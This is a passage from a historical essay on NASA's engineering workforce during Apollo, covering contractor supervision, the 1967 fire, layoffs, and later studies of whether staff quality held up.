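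NASA drew its engineers from a narrow part of the population. Levine describes the staff of the 1960s as mostly white and male, especially in senior jobs. President Johnson ordered agencies in September 1965 to run active equal opportunity programs, but until 1971 NASA left this to two offices that handled it part-time. In 1973, 3.4 percent of its scientists and engineers were black. Levine defends the agency by noting that only 3.5 percent of all American scientists and engineers belonged to minority groups. That is a fair answer to the charge that NASA did worse than other employers of engineers, but it doesn't account for people who could have become engineers and never had the chance.

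### The engineers Fries interviewed

The statistics give little sense of who these engineers were. To find people to interview, Fries asked NASA managers to suggest engineers they considered representative. This was a reasonable way to find typical careers, but managers probably didn't suggest many people who had done badly, and they could easily have forgotten those who had left early.

One chapter covers engineers born between 1932 and 1948, who were between 10 and 26 when NASA opened. Several came from families with little money. Smith, born in 1934, grew up outside Oneonta, a railroad town in New York State. His father worked in the railroad's repair shops and later ran its storeroom, and his mother sometimes worked as a legal secretary. George Sieger, who later worked in mission operations in Houston, lost his father as a small boy, and his mother supported the family by running a boarding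 house in Toledo, Ohio.

Smith was a good student whose parents wanted him to attend Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, but he went to a two-year technical college, left to train as a Navy pilot and returned to study on the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education. Kraemer thinks that such benefits, along with military scholarships and draft exemptions for engineering students and government engineers, let NASA and its contractors mobilize engineers in unprecedented numbers. The country had been paying to educate engineers since the 1940s. Through these exemptions the draft helped NASA, whereas it had taken young scientists away from Los Alamos until the Army agreed to send them back in uniform.

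School results could be a poor guide to ability, as Paul Dussault's record shows. Born in Chicago in 1932, he decided to do as little as possible in high school and worked out how many days he could miss without failing automatically. He dropped out of a junior college, served as a paratrooper during the Korean War and worked in the stockyards. The University of Illinois then admitted him because it took students regardless of grades. While he was there, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and he helped calculate its orbit.

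NASA's Marshall center hired him in 1960, before he had finished his master's thesis, and his colleagues were irritated that he worked on it there. He soon left. After more study and a job at Lockheed, he joined another NASA center and completed a doctorate at Stanford on an agency fellowship. His thesis included a way to keep a satellite where it could relay signals from the far side of the Moon. He wrote to George Low, a senior NASA official, about the danger of having no contact with astronauts there, and received a brief note of thanks.

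An employer who screened applicants by their school grades would have rejected Dussault immediately. But his success is weak evidence that grades don't matter, because an engineer with the same record who turned out to be mediocre was much less likely to appear in the book.

### The age of mission control

Popular accounts often give the average age of mission control staff during Apollo 11 as 26 or 28. They rarely explain who was counted, and including the back-room specialists who advised the controllers could change the average, so neither figure is established.

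An average age of 28 is plausible on a rough check. Someone who was 28 in July 1969 and had finished college at 22 graduated in 1963, when Houston was hiring fastest. Flight control was also a new profession, so the center could not simply recruit older people who had done it before. An average of 26 is harder to believe, because the flight directors were in their thirties and many others in the room would have had to be under 26.

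Either figure would describe one unusual group. NASA's engineers as a whole must have been older, because the agency had inherited thousands of people from organizations that predated it and most of its recruits came from other jobs.

### Engineers who became managers

Most of the engineers who stayed moved from the work they had trained for into management. More than four fifths of those NASA recruited in its first decade did so, according to Kraemer, who takes the figure from the book she published earlier under the name Fries. Among older engineers who had joined before 1960, over 90 percent ended their careers as managers.

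She blames the civil service, which tied promotion and pay mainly to supervising others. An engineer could in principle reach a senior grade on technical ability alone, but NASA's staff believed that only a few exceptional people did. Some engineers welcomed the move into management because they feared their technical knowledge would go out of date, or because managing a project let them use what they knew on a larger scale. Others had little inclination for management.

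Changes like these can lower an agency's talent quality even if it never hires weaker people. NASA had chosen these people as engineers and tested most of them for technical work, but by the mid-1960s it needed many of them to oversee contractors' engineers.

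## 1961–1969: Supervising Apollo's contractors and correcting poor work

NASA's engineers moved into management partly because NASA kept only a small share of its technical work. Companies designed and built nearly all of Apollo's hardware, so the program's quality depended mostly on people NASA had not hired.

### How much of the work moved to contractors

Levine lists the scientists and engineers working for NASA and for its contractors in June of each year:

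| June | At NASA | At contractors | Contractors' per NASA's | Ratio in Levine's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3,500 | 7,300 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1964 | 12,400 | 68,800 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 1966 | 14,300 | 77,400 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The last column shows Levine's figures from his discussion of the table. His 1960 figure doesn't match his own data, and it makes the change look larger than it was. In the table, the ratio grew about two and a half times and levelled off after 1964.

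Only a fifth of the contractors' employees were engineers. In total, contractors had about ten employees for each NASA scientist or engineer in 1960 and about 25 in 1966.

The contractors recruited mostly from other companies or from their own other divisions, and hardly at all from the government. So their growth, like NASA's, mainly moved experienced people from one employer to another. Scientists and engineers were still in short supply. According to the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), the country's supply of them was growing by about 6 percent a year, while the number doing research and development was growing by about 10 percent. By Levine's figures, NASA and its contractors needed 43,500 scientists and engineers at the start of 1963 and 68,600 a year later. A straight-line estimate from Labor Department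 figures puts the rise in national needs at roughly 80,000 a year, so the space program accounted for nearly a third of that year's increase.

NASA's payment terms gave contractors little reason to use these people well. In 1961 most of its research and development contracts covered all of a company's acceptable costs and added a fixed fee. A company that overran its budget still got its fee, so it had more reason to win contracts, often by bidding low, than to manage them carefully. From 1962 NASA moved toward contracts that tied profit to cost, delivery dates and performance. Converting the existing contracts for the Gemini and Apollo spacecraft took until 1965, and NASA found it hard to decide how much each goal should count.

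### Keeping people who could judge the work

David Bell, the budget director, led the group that wrote the 1962 report, usually called the Bell report, and Webb was a member. The group accepted that the government would continue to pay outsiders for most of its research, since over 80 percent of it already went to them. But it said that full-time officials must decide what work to do, who should do it and at what cost, and must supervise the work and evaluate the results.

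Officials can supervise contractors only if they understand the work. The Bureau of the Budget wanted the government to have enough competence of its own that outside advice "does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". It recommended giving government laboratories challenging work, because engineers who only read other people's reports lose the ability to judge them. It also warned that an agency could contract out one task after another, each time for good reasons, and end up unable to manage any of them.

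Levine doubts that the report changed NASA much, because the agency already accepted the principle. But NASA's leaders and its engineers disagreed about how closely to check a contractor. The sharpest dispute was over the second stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the Moon missions. North American Aviation built this stage in California and shipped it to von Braun's center in Alabama for testing. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, von Braun's engineers were taking every stage completely apart and examining each piece, which nearly halted production. Webb told them to stop, saying "We've got to trust American industry." At a meeting about the dispute, one of the engineers held up a rag and told Webb that this was what they were finding inside the stages.

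They settled on a rule that NASA would spend 10 percent of its funds on maintaining its own expertise and checking contractors. The account relies partly on a 1987 interview, so the dialogue may have been embellished over time. Both sides had a point, because the engineers had found real faults, but NASA could not rebuild every stage and land on the Moon by 1969.

### Contracts for services and engineering advice

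NASA also hired companies to work at its own centers. The simplest contracts covered routine services, such as the guards, janitors and motor pool that Trans World Airlines supplied at the launch center in Florida. Others covered computer programming, data processing and the upkeep of test equipment. The number of people working under such contracts rose from 3,525 in June 1962 to 33,768 in November 1967, when NASA had 34,281 employees of its own. The older laboratories used few contract workers; Langley had about 450 in 1968, compared with 4,200 civil servants.

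NASA argued that this freed its engineers for supervision, and that contractors could more easily hire people for a few years and then let them go. It could not show that the practice saved money. In 1967 auditors working for Congress estimated that civil servants would have cost 19 percent less on the contracts they checked at Marshall and 7.4 percent less on those at Goddard. There is no comparable estimate of the quality of the work, but NASA could easily see whether a guard was at the gate or a computer was running.

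Engineering advice was harder to check. NASA hired three companies for it:

- Bellcomm, which the telephone company AT&T created for NASA in March 1962, studied Apollo's requirements and missions for headquarters. It never had more than 200 people.
- General Electric worked on reliability and designed and ran the automatic equipment that tested spacecraft before launch. Its contract eventually called for almost a thousand people.
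- Boeing was brought in after the fire of January 1967 to check that the rocket and spacecraft would work together.

Seamans told Levine that NASA had first planned to do Bellcomm's work itself but had trouble recruiting people of the caliber it wanted and getting enough positions approved. NASA chose to pay AT&T for good engineers rather than fill the jobs with weaker ones.

The centers disliked having outsiders check them. In Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, Edward Miller of General Electric recalls that the Houston staff didn't want his company there and "considered us Headquarters spies". Houston's mission planners told Joseph Shea, a senior engineer at headquarters, that they had been doing the same kind of work as Bellcomm for two years. The centers had some reason to complain, because Bellcomm's people were not always on the scene and sometimes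 gave headquarters out-of-date information that the centers had to correct. But Bellcomm's people were also among the first to argue for the precise landings that later Apollo crews made.

NASA tried to prevent conflicts of interest by barring General Electric from major contracts for the rockets and spacecraft it was checking, but was less successful at avoiding dependence on contractors. Late in 1968 Gilruth wrote to Mueller that the Houston center had been "very weak" in systems engineering, analysis and trajectory work, and had developed almost no competence in reliability and quality assurance. He was asking for more staff, so he had a reason to emphasize the gaps. But directors seldom admit that their own center lacks a basic skill, and reliability was the skill Houston most needed to judge its contractors.

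### How systems management worked

Systems management means running a large engineering project through formal reviews, controlled design changes and a central program office. NASA needed it because Apollo had more than 500 contractors, and parts that worked alone often failed when engineers connected them. Mueller and Phillips had both worked on the Air Force's Minuteman missile and applied its methods to Apollo.

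In simplified form, a piece of hardware went through these steps:

1. The program office wrote a specification of what the hardware had to do. Where two companies' parts met, a separate document fixed the dimensions, electrical connections and so on, and both companies had to follow it.
2. The contractor prepared a basic design, and engineers from NASA and the company reviewed it before detailed work began.
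3. When most of the detailed drawings were ready, the engineers held a critical design review. This was the cheapest time to find a mistake, because changing a drawing costs much less than rebuilding a spacecraft.
4. The approved design became the baseline. Anyone who wanted to change it had to apply to a change control board, which considered the effect on cost, schedule and neighboring parts.
5. Company inspectors compared the finished hardware with the drawings, and government inspectors checked it again.
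6. Engineers tested the parts separately, then together, and finally as a complete vehicle. About a month before launch, managers reviewed every remaining problem and decided whether the vehicle was ready to fly.

The program office also had to trade cost, schedule and reliability against one another. Kennedy had set the deadline, and the astronauts' lives depended on reliability, so NASA mostly accepted higher costs.

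From 1961 the directors of NASA's centers reported to Seamans, while separate program offices at headquarters were responsible for results. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *NASA Seminar on Organization and Management* (1972), the center directors had trouble meeting the program offices' demands with the resources top management gave them. In November 1963 NASA put the centers under the program offices, so that the same people controlled the goals and the resources.

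The paperwork was also slow. Headquarters spent much of 1963 writing a specification book for Apollo, and many pages were stamped only "TBD", for "to be determined". North American won the contract to build the command module, where the astronauts would live, in late 1961. But a chronology on Apollo Explorer shows the company still working out how to send design changes through a change control board in August 1965. The critical design review of the improved command module, Block II, took place that December. NASA had therefore designed most of the original version, Block I, before it had the system meant to control its designs.

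### Delays and the 1965 review of North American

By 1964 NASA was far behind schedule. In September Seamans warned Mueller that NASA would not land on the Moon in the 1960s if the trends continued. Earl Hilburn, one of Seamans's deputies, studied how late NASA's projects were and found that the 103 flights already launched had an average delay factor of 1.70, which apparently means they took 70% longer than planned.

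Hilburn concluded that delays were generally worst at the newer centers, but his figures are weak evidence that fast hiring had lowered staff quality. Houston, where most engineers were newcomers, had an average delay figure of 1.92 across 24 flights, compared with 1.39 across 12 flights at Marshall, which had inherited von Braun's experienced team. That difference fits the worry about hiring, but Langley, one of the old NACA laboratories, did worse than Goddard, a new center founded by NASA. Houston also had to keep people alive in space. Hilburn himself blamed the largest cost increases on starting projects before anyone had fully defined the work.

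North American was in the most trouble. It was responsible for the command and service modules, the Saturn V's second stage and, through its Rocketdyne division, the engines for all three stages. NASA had chosen it for the second stage over Douglas, which already had a similar contract, because it wanted a third company able to work with liquid hydrogen. This strengthened the industry but left Apollo relying heavily on one company.

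Late in 1965 Phillips took a team to examine North American's management. The team wrote in the introduction to its report, which NASA has published, that it did so because of the company's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo needed. On 19 December Phillips sent his findings to Leland Atwood, the company's president.

Phillips mostly criticized management. The company kept missing deadlines and exceeding its budget, and it had spread responsibility for engineering, manufacturing and quality control over too many layers. It also shipped hardware that still needed thousands of hours of work. Phillips judged the workmanship to be below NASA's standard and noted that government inspectors were finding many faults the company's own inspectors had missed. His team did not question the basic design of the command module.

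The finding about inspectors is the most useful because a second group checked the same hardware and found many problems that the company's inspectors should have caught. The company's inspectors were either less skilled or under pressure to let problems pass.

Hiring more people had not solved the problem. According to Time's *Space Blind Spot*, NASA made the company cut 3,000 employees whom the agency considered unnecessary, after a year in which the Apollo contract ran $250 million over budget. NASA also sent extra inspectors to the company's plants. If NASA was right, either the company's last few thousand recruits had added very little or their supervisors had not found useful work for them.

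The Senate's space committee later called Phillips's review a proper step and praised its thoroughness. But Webb was apparently unaware of the report, according to NASA's introduction to the letter. Dryden, the most experienced scientist among NASA's three leaders, had died earlier the same month, and the agency never found anyone who could replace his judgment on technical disputes. It's impossible to know whether he would have heard about the report or acted on it.

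### The fire of January 1967

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a Block I command module on top of an unfueled rocket in Florida. The sealed cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. A fire started and spread within seconds. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died before anyone could reach them.

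President Johnson allowed NASA to investigate the accident itself. The Apollo 204 Review Board (1967) reported on 5 April, and its members agreed on every finding. Most members came from NASA, which makes the report's severity more convincing.

The board never identified what started the fire, though it thought an electrical fault in the wiring was the most likely cause. It blamed failures in workmanship, management and design.

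The wiring was the clearest evidence of poor workmanship. It had faults in manufacture, installation and repair as well as in design, and some of them had passed inspection. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, the board found the command module deficient in "design, workmanship and quality control".

The management failures were more numerous. Because there was no fuel in the rocket, the people responsible for the test had not classed it as hazardous, so the usual precautions for a dangerous test were not in place. Control of changes had also broken down. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not carried out, and it issued another 623 afterward. On the day of the test, 56 orders were still open, and nobody had defined which of them the engineers had to finish first. Records on Apollo Explorer also show that people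 had put items aboard without inspection papers.

The design failures made the fire deadly. The cabin contained a lot of material that burned easily in pure oxygen, some of it next to wiring, and the crew couldn't open the hatch quickly. NASA had a part in these choices, having told North American in August 1962 to use pure oxygen. The 1963 specification book required every part of the spacecraft to be designed to minimize the resulting fire hazard, so NASA had recognized the danger more than three years before the accident. But the company's rules and NASA's rules differed on which flammable materials could go into the cabin and where.

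I think better workmanship would have helped least of the three. Careful wiring would have made a spark less likely, but a spacecraft has miles of wire, and some of it will fail eventually. The crew would probably have survived the same spark if the cabin had contained less flammable material, been filled with a mixture of gases on the ground, or had a hatch that opened quickly.

The people who made these design choices were among the most experienced in the program. NASA had used pure oxygen in the Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fire, and its engineers had come to consider it safe enough. Engineers seek second opinions to catch such mistakes, but a second opinion helps little when everyone has learned from the same successes, because they tend to make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors.

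Seamans told Congress that North American "did not address itself properly to training its personnel", supervising them or inspecting their work. This is the most direct claim that poor preparation of workers contributed to the problems. But Seamans was defending NASA at the time, and nobody seems to have compared faults in the work of new and experienced staff on the same task.

The Apollo 204 Review Board worried that readers would treat its list of defects as a judgment of the whole space program. Investigators who take a burned spacecraft apart will find more faults than routine inspectors do, and no one had similarly examined a spacecraft that had flown safely.

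### What changed before the 1968 flights

The first crewed flight took place in October 1968, 21 months after the fire. By then, North American had fitted a hatch that opened outward within seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and protected the wiring better. On the launch pad, NASA now filled the cabin with 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen.

NASA also put Low in charge of the spacecraft program in Houston, replacing Shea, who had moved there from headquarters. North American replaced the head of the division that built the command module. Congress created a safety panel to advise NASA from outside the chain of command.

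Low took control of design changes himself. From June 1967 he chaired a board that met every week or so and included the senior engineers, an astronaut and the contractors' managers. By his count it met 90 times before the first landing, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. At about 19 changes a meeting, the board could not have examined each one in depth, but the people who understood the affected parts were in the room and could object before anyone changed the hardware.

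NASA had meant to give North American the contract for checking that the whole vehicle worked together, but after the fire it chose Boeing instead. Boeing's work included searching the spacecraft's circuits for unintended paths that electricity could take. Gilruth said that Houston had long wanted this analysis but had not had the people to do it. Hiring a contractor solved this shortage of skilled staff.

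Mistakes still got through. On the second test flight of the Saturn V, in April 1968, an engine in North American's second stage failed. The rocket's control system sent a signal to shut off the failed engine's fuel supply, but someone had crossed the wires, and the signal shut down a healthy engine too. This elementary error had passed every inspection, more than a year after the fire. The flight embarrassed NASA, but no one was hurt because there was no crew aboard.

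### Layoffs after the peak

Apollo's workforce shrank well before the first landing. Webb had expected money and staff to peak in 1965 or 1966, and the costs of the Vietnam War and Johnson's social programs tightened later budgets. The number of scientists and engineers at contractors fell by a third in two years, from 77,400 in June 1966 to 51,350. Levine's percentages imply that the whole workforce fell from about 395,000 to 246,000.

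NASA's own staff fell much less, from 34,126 in July 1967 to 31,733 in June 1969. Marshall lost the most, about 15 percent, because it had finished developing the Saturn rockets and had no project of similar size to follow them.

Civil service rules made it difficult for Marshall to raise its average quality by dismissing its weakest people when it had to shrink. An employee who lost a job could claim the post of someone with fewer rights to it, who could then claim another, so removing one person usually meant moving three or four. Marshall's officials built a computer model of these moves to find a way to lose the people they thought least qualified. The center had to give up this plan after a union won a court order that delayed the layoffs until April 1968.

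Many people also left by choice. Turnover among Marshall's research and development staff was three times as high as a year earlier, and young scientists and engineers left in especially large numbers, perhaps because the Army was hiring nearby. Some supervisors ended up in the same jobs as the people they had supervised. Von Braun thought the worst damage was to teams that had taken years to form. NASA could not easily replace those who left, and Marshall hired only one person for every fourteen it lost. Across the agency, the number of college students hired each year fell from 925 in fiscal 1966 to under 200 four years later.

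None of this stopped the landings, because most of the design work for them was done. But it hurt NASA's later projects, which had an older staff and fewer recruits.

### Whether supervision preserved standards

One reading of these events is that the hierarchy worked. Government inspectors caught faults that North American's inspectors had missed. Phillips identified the company's weaknesses 13 months before the fire. After the fire, NASA found and fixed what was wrong, then flew six successful crewed missions between October 1968 and November 1969, two of which landed on the Moon. Harold Finger, who ran NASA's management office from 1967, wrote in the foreword to Seamans's *Project Apollo* (2005) that the agency was itself competent in all the necessary areas and always kept final responsibility.

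However, six flights are too few to prove much. If each had carried a one-in-six chance of disaster, a risk NASA would never have knowingly accepted, all six would still have succeeded about a third of the time. Finger's view is also hard to reconcile with Gilruth's 1968 letter, which Gilruth wrote during the events rather than decades later.

The less flattering reading is that NASA repeatedly found out late that its standards had slipped. North American had been working for almost four years when Phillips reviewed it, and NASA's head apparently didn't know what Phillips had found. A year later the board described many of the same problems with quality control and unfinished work. Boeing started looking for faulty circuits only after three men had died.

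Both readings are partly right, because they concern different kinds of mistake. NASA's inspectors were good at noticing when hardware departed from the drawings, though the crossed wires show that they were far from perfect. Its managers were much worse at noticing when a design was dangerous, or at getting bad news to someone who could stop the work. Another layer of inspectors would have improved the wiring but would not have made anyone reconsider the use of pure oxygen.

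## 1969–2026: What later studies can say about staff quality

The bomb and the Moon landing are weak evidence that the staff behind them stayed good, because a program's success depends on much besides its staff. Since 1969 economists have measured some effects of the money both programs spent, and a political scientist has asked NASA's employees about its standards. But nobody seems to have measured whether later recruits were as good as earlier ones.

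### Why success proves little

Suppose a well-funded program is equally likely to have kept its standards or let them slip, and that it succeeds nine times in ten with good staff and seven times in ten with weaker staff. If it succeeds, the probability that its staff were good rises only from 50 percent to 56 percent (0.45 divided by 0.80). These numbers are invented, but in general, the more a program's other advantages favored success, the less we can infer about its staff from its success.

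Even 56 percent is too high, because nobody chose these two programs at random. In 1999 a group of news organizations asked opinion leaders to rank the most important events of the century. According to the foreword to NASA's discussion among Apollo's managers, the Moon landing came a close second to the splitting of the atom and its use in the war. Failed programs rarely make such lists. If we would only have studied programs that succeeded, we can't infer anything about their staff from that success.

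A more useful comparison is between projects that one organization staffed in similar ways but that ended differently. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes two attempts by OSRD, Bush's wartime research office, to obtain enough penicillin. In one, drug companies and a government laboratory learned to grow far more of the mold that makes it, and monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later. In the other, nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture tried to make penicillin artificially. OSRD had chosen them for their experience in chemical synthesis or their interest in penicillin. Some scientists promised results within months, but the effort did not succeed during the war.

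Gross and Sampat say the effort to synthesize penicillin failed because of unexpected scientific difficulties, poor exchange of information with the British, and a shortage of penicillin for testing. They don't mention weak recruits. Growing more mold was mainly a production problem, whereas nobody yet knew how to synthesize the drug.

How successful a project looks also depends on when we judge it. OSRD supported tests of over 14,000 possible malaria drugs in animals and 80 in people. The best-known result, chloroquine, came too late for the war, so soldiers took an older drug called atabrine. The researchers had little to show for the search in 1945, but chloroquine became one of the most important malaria treatments after the war.

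### Money, known science and a clear goal

For the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compared the two programs with the government's energy research after the oil crisis of 1973. She gives all costs in 2008 dollars:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research, 1975–1980 |
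|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $22 billion | $98 billion | $40 billion |
| Fiscal years | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Average cost per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending in peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of the economy in peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

At their peaks, the bomb project and Apollo took the same share of the economy. Apollo took a larger share of federal spending because that spending was a smaller part of the economy in the 1960s. Stine's percentages imply that it was about 40 percent of the economy at the bomb project's peak and about 18 percent at Apollo's.

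The energy programs of the late 1970s cost as much per year as Apollo, but people generally consider them less successful. Stine thinks the main differences were in the goals and the customers. The government wanted a bomb and a Moon landing for itself, and anyone could see whether it had them. The energy programs were meant to produce clean, profitable energy from varied sources, and they depended on private buyers choosing to use the results. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 partly because energy prices had fallen, so it might have closed even if its engineers had built excellent plants.

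Stine did not compare the programs' staffs, but a clear goal probably helps staff quality too. A supervisor can judge a recruit's work more easily when everyone agrees on what the finished product must do. The bomb project and Apollo may therefore have needed less talent to reach a given standard than a program whose leaders disagreed about its goal.

Neither program's funding was certain from the start. The first estimate for the bomb project was about $148 million, roughly a fifteenth of the final cost. In February 1944, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check without knowing what it was for. Webb denied that NASA ever had one, and wrote in his foreword to Levine's history that influential people had nearly cut Apollo to the point where NASA could not have been sure of succeeding. If those cuts had gone through and Apollo had failed, someone would probably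 have blamed hasty hiring, even though the engineers were the same.

Both programs could also build on existing science. According to Gross and Sampat, physicists understood the science of fission by the time OSRD transferred its fission research to the Army on 1 May 1943. This is true of the basic science, but the remaining work was harder than that suggests. Nobody yet knew that xenon would stop the Hanford reactor or that reactor plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. Still, most of the remaining jobs involved applying what physicists already knew, and it is easier to train people for that than for making discoveries.

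Government research also recruited many of the best scientists early. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's projects involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, as ranked in a standard directory of scientists. Many of them worked on radar and other weapons rather than the bomb. But if the wartime laboratories had good physicists, it was partly because most of the country's good physicists were already doing war work.

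### NASA spending and local productivity

Kantor and Whalley, two economists, studied whether NASA's contracts made American manufacturing more productive. They couldn't simply compare places that received contracts with places that didn't, because NASA chose companies that were already good at the relevant work. They needed a measure of who was suited to space work that did not depend on NASA's choices. For Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, they built one in three steps:

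1. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program to list the technologies that spaceflight required.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies, to find which industries in which counties already worked on them.
3. They compared the growth of these industries with that of others, before and after the space race began. Their data cover manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

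The two groups had grown at similar rates before the space race, which makes the comparison more credible. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the results, Kantor said that employment, capital and value added (the value of output minus the cost of materials) grew by 35 to 50 percent at the companies that received NASA money. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. The companies also did not become noticeably more productive, even by the early 1990s.

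Kantor and Whalley (2023) estimated in a working paper that each dollar NASA spent with contractors added about $1.60 in total to local output, similar to other government spending. In the published version, their estimate fell to about 30 cents, which Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, contrasts with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. A revision that large makes the exact figure unreliable, but in both versions they found no sign that NASA's contracts had made nearby companies more productive.

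Steady productivity inside the growing companies is weak evidence that the later recruits were not much worse, because value added is a poor measure of work that NASA paid for by reimbursing costs. If a contractor hired an engineer for $10,000 a year who did nothing useful, NASA paid the company back, and its value added rose by at least $10,000. The 3,000 employees whom NASA later made North American cut as unnecessary would have counted as productive until they left.

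Kantor and Whalley's working paper has one finding about individual people, based on tracking inventors through their patents. Inventors in space-related fields moved toward the places best prepared for space work, so contractors there were probably attracting some people who had already shown ability. This evidence is useful but leaves out most engineers, who never receive a patent.

### Wartime research contracts

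In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat found much larger and more lasting effects from wartime research. They collected records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and the patents that came out of them. They then divided American patents into clusters, each covering one area of technology in one county, and calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded.

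Clusters with high and low shares had grown at similar rates before 1940. A cluster with twice the share of another had gained about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to their prewar levels.

These figures cover only part of the Manhattan Project. OSRD spent about $19 million on fission before the Army took over, less than 1 percent of the bomb project's final cost. Gross and Sampat also added 388 patents from the Manhattan Project's own work to OSRD's, about an eighth of the 3,137 they counted. But their contract records don't include the Manhattan District's own contracts, such as those for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

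Patents also provide little information about the laboratory where staff quality mattered most. Gross and Sampat found only 14 government-funded patents in nuclear and X-ray technology in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, which then included part of Los Alamos. Los Alamos had over 2,000 staff by 1945, but their job was to build a weapon in secret.

The lasting growth is weak evidence that the wartime staff were good. Gross and Sampat found that it came from a wider mix of organizations, including new companies and others that moved in, rather than from the companies and inventors who had done the war work. The wartime laboratories may have started something valuable in places like Cambridge, Massachusetts, but other people did much of the later inventing.

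The two pairs of economists may have reached different results because they studied different kinds of program. OSRD worked on dozens of problems, and some of its technologies, especially in electronics, had many civilian uses. Kantor thinks Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. The studies also measured different outcomes, patents and productivity, and a company can patent more without becoming more productive. Both results could hold even if the two programs had equally good engineers.

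### Whether Apollo took talent from other fields

Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, told a Senate committee in 1963 that the space program was diverting talent and would damage almost every field of science and medicine. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a similar case in his 1964 book *The Moon-Doggle*.

NASA's programs needed only about 5 percent of the country's scientists and engineers in 1965, which is the usual reply to the claim that Apollo was emptying the country's laboratories. The figure does answer that claim, but other employers would have felt the growth in demand more than the total. The space program accounted for nearly a third of the growth in national demand in 1963, so a university or company hiring that year faced much more competition than the 5 percent suggests. The figure also counts every engineer equally, while Abelson was worried about the most talented.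 Nobody appears to have a figure for Apollo like OSRD's 78 percent of top physicists.

NASA also tried to replace the people it used by paying for several thousand students to study for doctorates through its Sustaining University Program. Webb wrote in his foreword to Levine's book that NASA's policy was to help its partners build their own strength instead of weakening them. But the program could not have helped much during the shortage, because a student who started a doctorate in 1962 would usually have finished in 1965 or later, when Apollo's hiring was nearly over.

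The economist Austan Goolsbee described another cost in 1998. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained researchers can't rise quickly, so when the government spends more, part of the money raises the pay of existing researchers. If a research budget rises by 10 percent and salaries rise by 3 percent, the government gets only about 7 percent more work. Goolsbee estimated that economists who ignored this effect may have overstated the benefits of government research spending by 30 to 50 percent. Other employers also have to pay the higher salaries or do without the researchers.

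Goolsbee's argument is about research spending in general, and his data start in the late 1960s, so they don't show what happened during Apollo's ramp-up. But his argument fits how NASA and its contractors hired, since they recruited mostly from other employers.

If the critics were right that NASA's hiring damaged other fields, that is mild evidence that Apollo's staff quality held, because NASA could not have done much damage by hiring people those fields didn't want. It would also mean that other fields lost good people to Apollo.

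War work and space work also trained people. Gross and Sampat think OSRD's projects prepared a generation of researchers and research managers for the following decades. If these people later returned to the fields they had left, their added experience would have reduced the harm to those fields, but nobody seems to have counted how many returned.

### What NASA's staff remembered

Howard McCurdy, a political scientist, came closer to studying staff quality directly. For *Inside NASA* (1993), he interviewed NASA veterans and surveyed its employees about the agency's culture. The veterans remembered an early NASA whose engineers did much of the technical work themselves, tested hardware extensively and accepted that some tests would fail. They also believed the agency had hired exceptional people. In their view, these standards weakened as NASA gave more work to contractors and added rules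 and paperwork. McCurdy placed much of the decline in the years after the Moon landings.

If he was right about the timing, the recruits of 1962 and 1963 didn't ruin the culture when they arrived. But any weakness in that group could have taken years to affect how NASA worked, because a recruit who was 28 in 1963 was 45 in 1980 and might have been running a division by then.

It is also hard to know how far to trust the veterans' memories. McCurdy did his research around the time of the 1986 *Challenger* accident, which killed seven astronauts and badly damaged NASA's reputation. People who are unhappy with an organization may remember its past as better than it was. But the veterans may have been right that NASA had declined, since Gilruth had complained in 1968 that his center lacked basic skills.

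The six managers in NASA's 1989 discussion, held for the landing's twentieth anniversary, had even more reason to think well of the early staff. Five had worked for NACA, and the sixth was Mueller. None had been an ordinary recruit during the hiring boom. Christopher Kraft, who had directed flight operations, recalled that the NACA people already knew how to work with aircraft manufacturers when the space program began, and that NASA and industry had grown up together. These recollections are valuable evidence about the people who built the organization, but they give almost no information about the three quarters of Houston's engineers in 1963 who had been there for less than two years.

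### Records that could settle the question

To find out whether quality fell, a researcher would need to compare recruits hired at different dates for the same kind of job at the same center. Personnel files would be the best place to start, since they should contain each person's education, earlier jobs, grade and performance ratings. From 1962, NASA's own examination also produced scores, which would help if the examiners kept the same standards as the need for staff became urgent.

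The researcher could then link the files to records of later careers, such as patents, publications and promotions. The study would have to allow for how much Apollo itself helped people's careers, because an average engineer with Apollo on his résumé might have been promoted over a better one without it. One solution would be to compare people NASA narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If NASA's marginal recruits in 1964 had done about as well before joining as those in 1960, that would be much better evidence that staff quality held up than the landing itself.

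Inspection records could provide a more direct measure of the work. If a contractor recorded who did each job, a researcher could compare faults in the work of people hired in 1961 and people hired in 1964 who did the same task in the same month under the same inspectors.

Many of these records will be hard to find. North American's space business passed to Rockwell and then to Boeing, so its files may have been lost or scattered. A 1973 fire at a federal records center near St. Louis destroyed about 80 percent of the Army's files on soldiers discharged between 1912 and 1960, probably including most of those on the Special Engineer Detachment.

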